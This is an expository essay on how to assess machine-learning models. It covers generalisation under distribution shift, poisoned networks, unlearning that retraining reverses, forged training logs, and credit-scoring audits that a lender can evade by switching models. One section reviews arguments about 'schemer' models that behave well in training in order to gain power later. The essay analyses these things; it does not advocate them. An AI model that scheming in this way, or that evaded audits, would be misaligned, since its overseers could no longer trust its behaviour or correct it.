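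In many of the comparisons, scores on the original test set and on new data were almost perfectly correlated. For example, 219 ImageNet classifiers did worse on a second set of photographs, which other researchers had gathered by repeating the original procedure. But after a standard rescaling of both scores, the old score accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the new one. For satellite images from later years, the figure was 98.4%.

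Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why this happens. The rescaling replaces each accuracy with the point z on a bell curve below which that share of the area lies, so an accuracy of 95% becomes 1.64. Suppose that the new data have a weaker signal and perhaps more noise. The theory then predicts that, for simple classifiers,

z on new data ≈ k × z on ordinary data

where k is the same for every model. If the signal falls to 70% of its former strength and the noise stays the same, k is 0.7. A model with 95% accuracy on ordinary data should then get about 87.5% on the new data, and one with 90% should get about 81.5%. Both lose accuracy, but the better model stays ahead.

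The theory assumes that the change in the data does not depend on the peculiarities of any one model. An attacker who studies a model and alters the inputs to exploit its weaknesses violates that assumption. Some changes that don't target any model also break the pattern, such as adding certain kinds of random noise to small images.

The two sets of results are compatible. Miller and colleagues compared models that ranged from weak to very accurate, and the ordinary score is a good guide across that range. D'Amour and colleagues compared models whose scores differed by a fraction of a point, so properties that the ordinary test does not measure can easily determine how the models rank. An assessor usually faces the second situation, because the developer has already discarded the weak models before the assessment begins.

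The pattern can fail badly even over a wide range. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumour tissue on slides from several hospitals, then tested them on slides from a new hospital, where the staining and imaging differed. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the familiar hospitals scored between about 50%, which is chance, and 95% on slides from the new one. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the variation, so the random seed cannot fully explain it.

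Later work suggests that averages hide other failures of this kind. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identified groups of images within well-known tests on which the usual pattern broke down, although it held for the test as a whole. According to MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Salaudeen trained thousands of models on data from one setting and looked for examples in a second setting that the most accurate models got wrong. Such a search will find some examples by chance, but the result is more convincing because the examples had something recognisable in common and the researchers set aside images that are simply hard to classify.

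The choice of test data may also make the ordinary score seem a better guide than it is. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular tests leave out the changes that would hurt a model relying on a misleading feature. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows how such a feature can reverse the usual pattern, using handwritten digits whose colour usually matched the right answer. When some training labels were wrong and the models fitted all of them anyway, the models that scored higher on the ordinary test scored lower once the colours became less reliable. The usual pattern returned when the labels were clean or training stopped early.

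Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, conclude that assessors cannot use an ordinary score to select the best model for changed data without a further assumption. If birds in the training photographs always appear in woodland, they cannot show whether a model should rely on the bird or the trees. The conclusion is logically correct, but assessors sometimes have good grounds for the further assumption. If many similar models have kept their ranking at new hospitals, it is reasonable to expect the next one to do so, though the tumour slides give assessors reason to check this first.

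### How much room bad networks take up

Models trained from different random seeds can get the same score and still differ, but most of the differences above are modest. A buyer worries more about a model that passes the test and then fails disastrously. Such models exist, but some researchers argue that training is extremely unlikely to produce one by accident.

In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019), Huang, Emam and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on new images. They trained one to read house numbers in street photographs, rewarding it both for correct answers on the training images and for wrong answers on a separate set from the same source, a method they call poisoning. The poisoned network got every training image right but only 28.2% of new ones. A normally trained network with the same design and starting weights also got every training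 image right and scored 97.1% on new ones.

They argue that normal training avoids the bad networks because good networks lie in larger regions of the space of possible weights. This space has one dimension per weight, and each point in it is one setting of all the weights. A good network is usually surrounded by a broad region where small changes to the weights do little harm to its performance on the training data. The region around a poisoned network is narrower, because the network has to give right answers on the training images and wrong ones on very similar images, and a small change to the weights disrupts this. Training that searches the space is therefore more likely to end up in the larger region.

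In a space with many dimensions, a small difference in width becomes an enormous difference in volume. Huang and colleagues trained one network with 269,722 weights, each of which is one dimension of the space. If one region in that space is 10% wider than another in every direction, its volume is larger by a factor of 1.1 to the power of 269,722, a number with over 11,000 digits. For the house numbers, Huang and colleagues estimated that the regions around good networks were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around bad ones.

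Martinetz and Martinetz (2023), in *Do Highly Over-Parameterized Neural Networks Generalize Since Bad Solutions Are Rare?*, support the idea with a theorem. A classifier with error rate E gets n random training examples right with probability (1 − E)^n, the formula behind the rule of three. As the training set grows, the classifiers with high error rates drop out fastest. Call a classifier bad if its error rate is at least ε above the lowest achievable, and let g be the fraction of all weight settings whose error rate is within ε/2 of the lowest. Among the settings that fit all the training data, the bad share is then, on average and under certain conditions, at most

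(1/g) × e^(−εn/2)

Suppose that ε is 10 percentage points and that one setting in a million is good enough to count towards g. With 1,000 training examples, the bad share is less than one in a quadrillion. With 200, the formula gives a limit of 45, which is useless because a share cannot exceed 1. The formula does not include the number of weights, although a larger network might have a smaller g.

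But both arguments concern networks that fail on new data from the training source, and an ordinary test easily catches those. The poisoned network would get all ten of ten random test images right about three times in a million. Neither argument shows that it is rare for a network to do well on the ordinary test and fail only on pixelated images or images from a new camera. D'Amour and colleagues' fifty networks came from ordinary training without poisoning, and most had accuracy below 25% on pixelated images.

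### Measuring the regions

These volume estimates are much less certain than their size suggests. The usual method starts from a trained network, picks random directions in the space of weights, and measures how far the weights can move in each before performance gets noticeably worse. It then estimates the volume by averaging those distances, each raised to the power of the number of weights. The few directions with very large distances dominate that average, and a random sample will almost certainly miss them.

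Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, found that the method tends to underestimate by millions of orders of magnitude. They improved it by sampling more often in directions where the network seems to tolerate change, and correcting for this in the average. The corrected method is still more likely to underestimate than to overestimate by much, so when two versions of it disagree, the larger estimate is probably closer to the truth, though Scherlis and Belrose don't know how close.

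They used their method to estimate the chance that random weights would behave almost exactly like a particular small language model with 31 million weights, and got one in a number with 360 million zeros. The estimate measures how precisely the weights have to be set. It doesn't mean that training was lucky to find the model, since training adjusts the weights step by step towards better predictions.

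Scherlis and Belrose also compared a normal image classifier with a poisoned one. The poisoned network had the larger region for much of training but the smaller one at the end. They see this as broadly consistent with the idea that training tends to find large regions. However, they think the strictest version of that idea, in which the chance of finding a network depends only on its prior probability and its fit to the data, is probably false for real networks.

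*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, November 2025) confirmed the result for poisoned networks on two more collections of images. Adding wrongly labelled examples equal to about 3% of the training set was enough to shrink the region noticeably. The only exceptions were a few lightly poisoned networks on one collection, which the researchers attributed partly to measurement error.

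They also found that excellent networks can occupy small regions. A network trained on all 60,000 images in a collection of handwritten digits also fits any 600 of them, and it reads new digits far better than a network trained on those 600 alone. But it sits in a much smaller region when judged only by its fit to the 600, and training on the 600 never finds it. Networks in large regions are therefore easy to find but not necessarily good. With enough varied training data, the networks that are easy to find also tend to be good, but this may not hold for kinds of input that the data left out.

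Fan and colleagues add that many small regions could together have more volume than one large one. Estimating how likely training is to produce a bad network requires the total volume of all the bad regions, and comparing one good network with one poisoned network does not provide that total.

### Counting possible schemers

A parallel dispute concerns AI models that behave well in training for bad reasons. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls a model a schemer if it does what its trainers reward in order to gain power later. One argument for expecting schemers is that they could have almost any long-term goal, since power would help with nearly all of them, whereas a model that behaves well because it wants what its trainers want, or wants the reward itself, must have a fairly specific goal. If training picks from the models that earn high reward without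 favouring any type, it will probably pick a schemer.

Carlsmith puts little trust in the literal count, since nobody knows that training picks goals so evenly. He prefers a looser argument, that because there are many ways to become a schemer, we should take the possibility seriously until somebody explains why training would avoid it. He estimated the chance of scheming at about 25% for models that are capable of it and trained by standard methods.

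Nora Belrose, who later worked on the volume estimates, and Quintin Pope replied in a 2024 essay, *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom*. They pointed out that the same reasoning would show that neural networks cannot generalize, because far more of the functions that fit the training data give nonsense on new inputs than get them right. Yet trained networks usually get new inputs right, so training evidently does not pick evenly among those functions. They also object that the count depends on how one divides up the possibilities, and that there is no privileged way to divide up goals.

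This is a good reply to the literal count, but it is weaker against the looser version, because a schemer differs from a network that has merely memorised its training data. A memoriser fails on new inputs from the same source, so every successful test of an ordinary network is evidence against memorisation. A schemer would do well on those inputs, so the general success of neural networks is evidence against schemers only to the extent that it shows that training favours simple solutions and that scheming is more complicated than the alternatives.

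The main dispute is whether scheming is more complicated than simply behaving well, which is partly a question about volume. A model that works out how to behave well each time, to serve some other goal, might need more precisely set weights than one that just behaves well. Or, if the model already plans ahead for other purposes, the extra reasoning might add very little to what is needed. Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates will eventually help detect scheming, but so far they have only compared a normal network with one trained to make mistakes.

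### Rare by accident, common by selection

If harmful networks take up very little volume, and training finds networks roughly in proportion to their volume, an assessor has good reason to think that a disastrous hidden fault is unlikely to arise by accident. She needs a reason other than the test result, because a pass does not change the odds between a safe model and one whose fault the test cannot catch. At present, the volume argument provides one mainly for faults that an ordinary test would catch anyway.

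The argument also gives no protection against someone who wants a bad network. Bad networks are almost impossible to find by chance, but Huang and colleagues found them easily by changing the training objective. On a simple problem with two intertwined spirals of points, they started from successive stages of a normal training run and found a bad network close to each one.

Developers can unintentionally produce a milder version of this effect by keeping only the models that pass. Suppose that one training run in 1,000 yields a model that relies on a shortcut that works on the test but fails in use. Models with the shortcut always pass, but the test is so hard that only 1% of other models do. Out of 100,000 runs, 100 models with the shortcut will pass, along with 999 others. Keeping only the models that pass therefore raises the share with the shortcut from 0.1% to about 9%.

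The size of the effect depends on how much the fault helps a model pass. A fault that doesn't affect the score stays as rare as it was. Training directly on cases like those in the test, as in Anthropic's experiments on older Claude models, strengthens the effect because it rewards whatever raises the score.

An assessor can reduce the problem by withholding a stress test that the developer has never used to train or choose models. The test has to match the intended use, since a network that does well on pixelated images may do no better than the others on blurred ones. For the eye-screening software, the test would need photographs from every type of camera in the clinics that plan to use it.

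## Unlearning: models that behave alike until they are retrained

A stress test can only find faults that affect a model's outputs. Two models can give almost the same outputs on all the text an assessor tries but respond very differently to further training. This is a particular problem for unlearning, which means changing a trained model to remove some knowledge, an ability or traces of certain data. A developer may want a model to lose a dangerous skill, or the law may require the removal of one person's records. Training a new model without the unwanted data would achieve either aim, but it is so expensive that developers try to alter the finished model instead.

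According to Georgiev, Park and colleagues, researchers generally judge unlearning by training new models without the unwanted data and measuring how far the unlearned model's predictions are from those of the new models. Lee, Foote and colleagues reduced that distance almost to zero in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), then checked whether the unwanted ability was really gone.

### Imitating a model that never saw Korean

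Lee and colleagues began with two small language models of the same design, each with 100 million weights. One, the oracle, was trained on about a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English. The other, the reference model, was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. The oracle behaves as a perfectly unlearned model should, because it was never trained on Korean.

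They then trained the reference model to imitate the oracle on both English and Korean text. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training pushed the reference model's probabilities towards the oracle's. On Korean text, it had to become as bad at predicting the next token as the oracle was. The measure of the match was the KL divergence, the sum over all tokens of

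p × ln(p/q)

where p is the oracle's probability for a token and q is the imitator's. It is zero only if the two models agree on every probability. If the oracle gives two tokens 50% each and the imitator gives them 60% and 40%, it is about 0.02. In the experiment it fell close to zero. That is a much stricter standard than giving the same answers, since two models can choose the same word with very different confidence.

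A third model started from random weights, learned to imitate the oracle in the same way, and also came to match it closely. The three models therefore behaved almost identically on English and Korean text, although nobody could check every possible input.

Finally, Lee and colleagues trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, using about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean text the reference model had been trained on. They tried ten learning rates, which set how much each step changes the weights, and used the best result at each stage, as a determined attacker would. The reference model quickly got better at predicting Korean. The oracle and the model that had started from random weights improved much more slowly, at about the same speed.

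The same thing happened with arithmetic, in models with 300 million weights. The oracle was trained on addition and subtraction, while the reference model was also trained on multiplication and division. After learning to imitate the oracle, the reference model again recovered the missing skill much faster than the other two. But even the oracle reached about 50% on multiplication and division under the strongest retraining. Any of these models could learn the skill, but their outputs before retraining did not show that one of them could do so with much less retraining.

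### Why the starting weights matter

A toy example shows how two models can give the same outputs but learn at different speeds. Suppose part of a model multiplies its input by u × v, and the task requires this product to be 1. Both models have u = 0, but v is 1 in the first and 0.01 in the second. Since the product is 0 in both, they give the same output on every input.

Training changes each weight according to how much a small change in it would reduce the error. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step makes these changes:

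u increases by 0.1 × (1 − uv) × v

v increases by 0.1 × (1 − uv) × u

In the first step, u rises by 0.1 in the first model and by only 0.001 in the second. The product passes 0.9 after 15 steps in the first model and 66 in the second. The first model is faster because it started with one of the two factors it needed, which didn't show in the product while the other factor was zero.

*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal account by one of the paper's co-authors, gives a similar explanation for real networks. Most unlearning methods change the weights only slightly, so the structure that supported the ability remains, and further training can reconnect it instead of rebuilding it. The co-author admits having no formal argument that this must be so, but the model that started from random weights makes the explanation plausible. It imitated the same outputs as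 the reference model did, but it had never learned Korean, and it learned the language slowly when retrained.

Standard unlearning methods left the same weakness. One of them trains a model to spread its probabilities evenly on unwanted material. In the arithmetic experiment, it cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to about 1%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 87.5% to 79.5%. The model quickly recovered the removed skill when Lee and colleagues retrained it, although a fixed test set of multiplication problems given before retraining would have suggested that the unlearning had almost completely succeeded.

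Adding a second stage, distillation, gave a better result. In this stage, a new model with random starting weights learns to imitate the unlearned one. The new model learned the unlearned model's behaviour but relearned the unwanted skill much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the data. This depends on the first stage working well. One unlearning method left 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, and the model distilled from it was less resistant to relearning.

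Distillation takes nearly as much computing as training from scratch, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights by shrinking them and adding random noise. They then trained the damaged model to imitate the undamaged one. More damage made the result more resistant to retraining but took more computing to repair. At its strongest setting, the method produced a model as resistant as one trained without the unwanted data, using 60–80% of the computing.

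The co-author concludes that unlearning probably can't both take little compute and withstand a determined attacker. These results fit that conclusion, but they cover only a few methods on small models, so a better method could still exist.

### Published weights and customers who retrain

A hidden ability of this kind may do no harm if the developer keeps the weights private and never trains the model again. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download and retrain them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A developer that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers has more control, because it can screen their data and test the result. But customers can make a model less safe without meaning to. In Fraser and colleagues' experiments, even harmless further training had this effect.

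A claim that a published model lacks a dangerous ability therefore needs to be tested by retraining a copy. The output test gives little evidence of whether the model never had the ability or merely stopped showing it, but retraining distinguishes the two. An assessor could report, for instance, that the model solved fewer than 10% of multiplication problems after 500 steps of training on 2 million tokens, at each of ten learning rates. A buyer could compare that amount of training with what an attacker can afford.

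Retraining is still a fixed test, and an attacker may use more data or a method that the assessor didn't try. The result is also hard to interpret without an oracle for comparison, since a capable model may learn the skill quickly even if it never had it before. Lee and colleagues could train an oracle because their models were tiny. A developer who could afford to train one at full size could release it instead of using unlearning. Assessors of large models will probably have to compare smaller versions and assume the difference carries over to full size.

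### Two networks that draw the same skull

Retraining can also have different side effects on two models that behave alike. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using simple networks that each take a pixel's position and return its colour. The finished picture shows a network's output for every pixel, and therefore its entire behaviour, which nobody could display for a language model.

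One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and picked the most interesting ones, and the software varied the networks that had drawn them. After many generations, one line of networks produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues took a network of equivalent design with random weights and trained it in the ordinary way to reproduce that picture, and the two skulls look identical.

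The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the bred network, one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth and another made it wink, and the picture generally still looked like a skull. In the trained network, changing any single weight produced meaningless distortions. The difference seems to come from how each network builds the picture. The bred network forms a symmetrical pattern in its early layers and uses it for both sides of the face, while in the trained network the two sides match only in the final layer.

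Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure fractured, because it handles one concept in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because those pieces also affect unrelated things. If large language models have this structure, removing one ability without disturbing others would be difficult, as Lee's co-author also argues. An assessor would need white-box access to check whether a model has it.

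The evidence comes from a few small pictures, and the researchers present the extension to language models as a hypothesis. They chose examples that showed both networks at their best, and they published all the others. When they changed many weights together in random directions, the difference between the networks remained. They have much less evidence from language models. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got a similar sum about chickens, ducks and geese wrong all three times. This could mean it added different objects in different ways, but six trials of an old model don't establish that.

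The tidier network is not necessarily safer either. If one weight controls one ability, an attacker may find it easier to restore that ability without damaging the rest of the model. The toy lender's model with a switch was perfectly tidy, and it matched Model A on every applicant until somebody turned the switch on.

### Proving that someone's data are gone

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Suppose a developer trains a model on someone's records, is asked to delete them, and later says the model has unlearned them. That person, or a regulator acting on their behalf, may want proof.

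Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a model's final weights cannot prove that it has unlearned data. At each training step, the program takes a small batch of examples, calculates how each one would change the weights, and applies the average change. Different batches can produce the same average change.

A model with a single weight w might predict y as w × x. Its error on an example is half the squared difference between its prediction and the true y. Training on that example changes w in proportion to (y − wx) × x, which equals x × y when w = 0.

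| Batch | First example (x, y) | Second example (x, y) | x × y for each | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 2) | (2, 2) | 2 and 4 | 3 |
| Replacement | (1, 1) | (1, 5) | 1 and 5 | 3 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, both batches move w to 0.3, although they share no examples. Nobody could tell from the new weight which batch the developer used.

A regulator might therefore ask for a full training log, with the weights and the batch at every step. She can repeat each step and check that it produces the next set of weights, allowing a small error because different computers give slightly different results. Thudi and colleagues point out that a dishonest developer can forge this log. The developer can leave the model unchanged and edit the real log, replacing only the batches that contained the deleted records with substitutes that pass the check.

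They tried this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. To replace a batch, they drew many random batches from the remaining images and kept the one whose effect on the weights was closest to the original's. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights differed from the real ones by a distance of only about one millionth. Large batches make forging easier because averages over many examples vary less. The probability that a batch's effect differs from the overall average by more than ε is at most

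σ²/(bε²)

where b is the number of examples in the batch and σ² measures how much the effects of single examples vary. A batch 100 times larger reduces this limit by a factor of 100. If two batches are both within ε of the average, they are within 2ε of each other.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, so the developer has to prove that it carried out a suitable procedure correctly. A forger picks other people's data to copy the effect of the records that someone asked to delete, and *zkUnlearner* (2025) notes that this effect then persists in the model. If other people's data could have produced the same weights by coincidence, the person who asked for deletion may have lost nothing.

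### How exact the match has to be

Baluta (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, disputed that such forgeries work. She and her colleagues required the replacement batch to give exactly the same weights. Exactness matters, they found, because small errors grow during later training and lead to noticeably different final models. They proved that no forgery is possible at a training step that meets certain conditions, which anyone with a training log can check. Every step they sampled met the conditions, including steps that the earlier method had classed as forgeable.

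The toy example has an exact forgery because it has only one weight to match. In a real network, a substitute batch has to produce the right change in every weight at once, and the forger can choose only from a limited set of genuine examples. Thudi and colleagues showed that a very close match is possible, but this does not show that an exact one is likely.

Insisting on no error is often impractical, however. Computers round numbers as they go, so the order of addition can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Software for training networks often changes the order to suit the chip. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, accept that a regulator with the original hardware and software could demand an exact match, but consider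 this unrealistic in general.

They suggest allowing only as much error as honest recalculation produces. They measured that error for several kinds of network and found that existing forgeries exceed it, often by several orders of magnitude. A regulator who set the allowance this way would catch these forgeries. The error of a millionth in Thudi and colleagues' experiment should be compared with the rounding error in the same calculation, even though it is small in absolute terms.

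Better forgeries may still be possible. For simple networks, Suliman and colleagues show that finding an exact substitute means solving a set of linear equations, which can have infinitely many solutions. Most are useless to a forger because they require impossible pixel values or invalid labels. The researchers conjecture, but have not proved, that finding a valid one may be computationally infeasible. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) gives an upper bound on the volume of possible data points that could replace a deleted one within a given error. Turning that volume into a probability of successful forgery requires a further assumption about how the data are distributed.

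Baluta's reply therefore weakens the practical threat more than it weakens the original argument. The final weights alone still do not show which data produced them. A complete log is much better evidence if the regulator can repeat the calculations accurately enough.

### Evidence about the procedure

An accurate training log is weak evidence that a model has not learned from the deleted records unless training started from random weights, a condition that Suliman and colleagues state explicitly. A developer could start with a model that had already learned from those records, train it further on permitted data, and hand over an accurate log of only the second stage. Lee and colleagues' reference model shows what could survive that further training. An auditor can guard against this by choosing the random seed for the starting weights before the developer retrains.

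The developer may also refuse to show anyone its data and weights. For this case, *zkUnlearner* proposes a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the developer prove it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data used. The scheme includes defences against two known ways of forging batches. One of these forgeries works only if the developer controls the choice of examples, which is supposed to be random.

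At least one regulator has accepted much simpler evidence, a sworn statement. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo-storage company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had developed with its users' photographs, and to confirm the deletion in writing under penalty of perjury. Such a statement is evidence about the procedure, and its value depends on the company's honesty and the risk of punishment for lying. It is also easier to verify that a company has stopped using a whole model than that it has removed one person's records from a model it still uses.

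## Credit-scoring audits: whether the tested model is the one in use

A financial regulator who audits a lender often has no training log and no access to the model's weights. She sends the lender a set of loan applications and records which ones its model approves. She then checks how often the model correctly predicted who would repay, and whether it approved different groups at similar rates. Researchers usually measure equal treatment by the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' approval rates. If a model approves 60% of men and 50% of women, the gap is 10 percentage points.

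The accuracy check has its own weakness because it requires knowing who repaid. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) points out that a lender learns this only about people it lends to, and that it can take years. The applications with known outcomes therefore come mostly from people whom an earlier model or a loan officer approved, so they are not a random sample of all applicants. The approval gap doesn't have this problem, because the regulator can compute it from the decisions alone.

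### Equally accurate models

Suppose the model passes both checks. Many other models would have done about as well on accuracy. Researchers call these the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the term to the field in 2001. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) defines two models as belonging to the same set if they differ by no more than a chosen amount on every performance measure the developer cares about.

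Two credit-scoring models with the same accuracy can treat the same applicant differently. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, trained models on the records of 30,000 credit-card clients to predict who would default, and the models were right about 82% of the time. Two models with that accuracy are each wrong about 18% of clients. Because the predictions are yes-or-no, the models disagree whenever only one of them is wrong, so they could disagree about as many as 36% of clients. With six such models, if their errors fell on mostly different clients, there could be no client on whom all six agree.

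Real models usually disagree much less often than their error rates allow, because they tend to make errors on the same cases. D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers, which differed only in their random seed, disagreed on 16% of ordinary photographs, when their error rates would have allowed 48%. But *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) reports that on some real datasets, almost equally accurate models can make highly conflicting predictions. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends the idea to models that estimate a risk, and suggests that users could decline to rely on an estimate when competing models conflict.

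In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) argue that the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to report accuracy for individual people as well as for whole datasets. They propose that a developer retrain its model several times, keep the versions with similar accuracy, and count how often their decisions differ for each person. If four of ten versions would reject an applicant and six would approve, a loan officer should probably review the case herself. The method requires no new theory and works with any type of model, although the retrained versions are only a small part of the Rashomon set, which contains all models with similar accuracy.

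### A fairer model of the same accuracy

Equally accurate models can also differ in how they treat whole groups. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 70 of the men and 60 of the women would repay.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Men approved | 80 | 60 |
| Women approved | 50 | 60 |
| Wrong decisions | 20 | 20 |
| Approval gap | 30 points | 0 |

Model C approves every man who would repay and 10 who would not, and it turns away 10 women who would repay. Model D turns away 10 men who would repay, approves five women who would not, and turns away five women who would. Both are 90% accurate, but they may not be equally profitable, since Model D lends to fewer people who default but turns away more who would repay.

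In 2022 Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas discussed the opportunities and concerns this creates. A lender may be able to treat groups more equally without losing accuracy, but a person's loan may also depend on an arbitrary choice between models.

The opportunity has legal consequences in the United States, where some laws let a person challenge a neutral-looking policy for having an unjustified effect on a protected group. Laufer and colleagues describe such a challenge in three steps. First, a rejected applicant shows that approval rates differ between groups. The lender then replies that its model serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting defaults. The applicant can still win by producing a less discriminatory alternative, which serves that need equally well with a smaller gap in approval rates. If the lender uses Model C, Model D might be such an alternative.

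*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a lender defending its model should have to show that it made a reasonable search for less discriminatory alternatives before adopting the model. Even then, an applicant could win by finding a good alternative that the lender had missed.

But an applicant suing a lender can easily produce an alternative model that only looks good. Laufer and colleagues describe a rule that approves exactly those people in the lender's old data who repaid, and everyone who applied later. It has perfect accuracy on the first group and no approval gap on the second, but no lender could use it. By the time of a lawsuit, the applicant has seen all the data, so the court has no new data on which to test her model. Laufer and colleagues propose that the court ask whether the alternative could reasonably be expected to work on new applicants,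 partly by comparing its complexity with that of the original.

They also prove that finding a model with a smaller gap and no loss of usefulness is computationally intractable in general. This seems to matter less in practice, since some of the alternative models they generated at random had smaller gaps on new data, occasionally with no loss of usefulness. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, are more optimistic about searching for fairer models. They found that a model picked at random from the Rashomon set is much less fair than the fairest one in it, so a lender that considers only accuracy is unlikely to end up with a fair model by luck. However, their set includes every possible list of decisions about the applicants, and they acknowledge that ordinary training might never produce some of these lists.

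The legal argument has weakened since then. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule under which the main US law on equal access to credit no longer supports claims based on effects alone. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the Bureau had never taken that position in the nearly 50 years since the law was first implemented, and the rule was to take effect on July 21. In August, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing such claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026). Two civil-society groups sued over the Bureau's rule on October 29, according to their lawyers' press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). If the rule stands, American lenders will have much less legal reason to look for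 Model D.

### Switching models after the audit

A lender could also pass the audit with Model D and then use Model C. Or it could switch to a model that gives the same answers to all the audited applications, so a regulator who resubmitted them would not detect the change. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (*Adversarial Multiplicity*, 2026) found that a developer can choose among equally accurate models to suit its own interests and still pass audits based on black-box access.

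In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) asked how an auditor could reach a conclusion that still holds after such a switch. They assume that the lender declares what type of model it uses, such as a decision tree, and answers truthfully during the audit. The lender may then adopt any model of that type that is consistent with the recorded answers. The audit is manipulation-proof if all those models have nearly the same approval gap. This is stricter than requiring an estimate of the audited model's gap.

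Knowing the type of model can help a great deal. For the toy lender with three unknown weights, the scores of three well-chosen applications determined every other score. Yan and Zhang's auditor tries to do something similar with yes-or-no decisions, choosing each application based on earlier answers to rule out as many troublesome models as possible. Yan and Zhang proved that finding the smallest number of applications needed is intractable in general. Their practical version requires the auditor to train many models of the lender's type, and they tried it only on linear models and small datasets.

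Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that for sufficiently flexible models, clever questions don't help at all. Suppose there are 5,000 men and 5,000 women who might apply, and the regulator tests 500 of each. The lender approves half of the tested men and half of the tested women. If its type of model can produce any pattern of decisions, the lender can then switch to one that approves every untested man and no untested woman. It now approves 95% of men and 5% of women, without contradicting a single recorded answer. It could equally do the reverse, so the gap could lie anywhere between 90 points in favour of men and 90 points in favour of women. In general, the width of that range, as a fraction, is

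2 − (share of men tested) − (share of women tested)

which here is 2 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.8, or 180 points. The formula depends on how many people of each group the regulator tested, and on nothing else about them. No way of choosing the applications can therefore beat a random draw with the same number from each group.

Random sampling is still a good way to measure the gap of the model the regulator tested. It fails if the lender then switches models, because the lender chooses the replacement after seeing the sample, much as a developer can overfit to a known test set. If the regulator later draws fresh applications that the lender cannot recognise, ordinary sampling statistics apply to the replacement too.

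No real type of model can produce every pattern of decisions on every applicant. Godinot and colleagues therefore extended the argument to models that can fit any answers on a set the size of the audit and decide almost entirely by group elsewhere. For these models, the proof gives only a lower limit on how far the gap can move, so it is less conclusive. They also analysed a simple program that memorises decisions about some applicants and rejects everyone else. With 1,000 applicants and room to memorise 500, the gap could still vary by about 100 points even with the best choice of 300 test applications.

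The experiments used data on students' exam results, criminal reoffending and income, and tested a tenth of the people in each dataset. On the income data, the platform had almost no room to change the gap with simple linear models, but had nearly the largest possible range with the most flexible tree-based models. The student data covered only 395 people, so even simple models could fit it closely and were hard to audit. The effect was much smaller on the reoffending data, where none of the models could fit arbitrary answers well.

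These are worst cases, and the lender in the example above would soon lose money because it would be lending without regard to repayment. A lender that wanted to stay profitable would have much less freedom, though Models C and D show that it could still have a considerable amount. A regulator can reduce that freedom by requiring a simple type of model, provided she can verify that the lender uses it.

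### Comparing the answers with other evidence

The lender may also cheat during the audit itself. Godinot and colleagues' 2026 paper cites a Reuters investigation of Meta, which monitored the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements. Meta then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that came up, instead of filtering scams systematically.

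Hiding an approval gap can take very few false answers. Changing one decision moves a group's approval rate by 1 divided by the number of people tested from that group. To hide an excess gap, the lender therefore has to change at least

(actual gap − permitted gap) × (size of the smaller group in the audit)

decisions. With 200 men and 200 women, it can hide one percentage point with two false answers.

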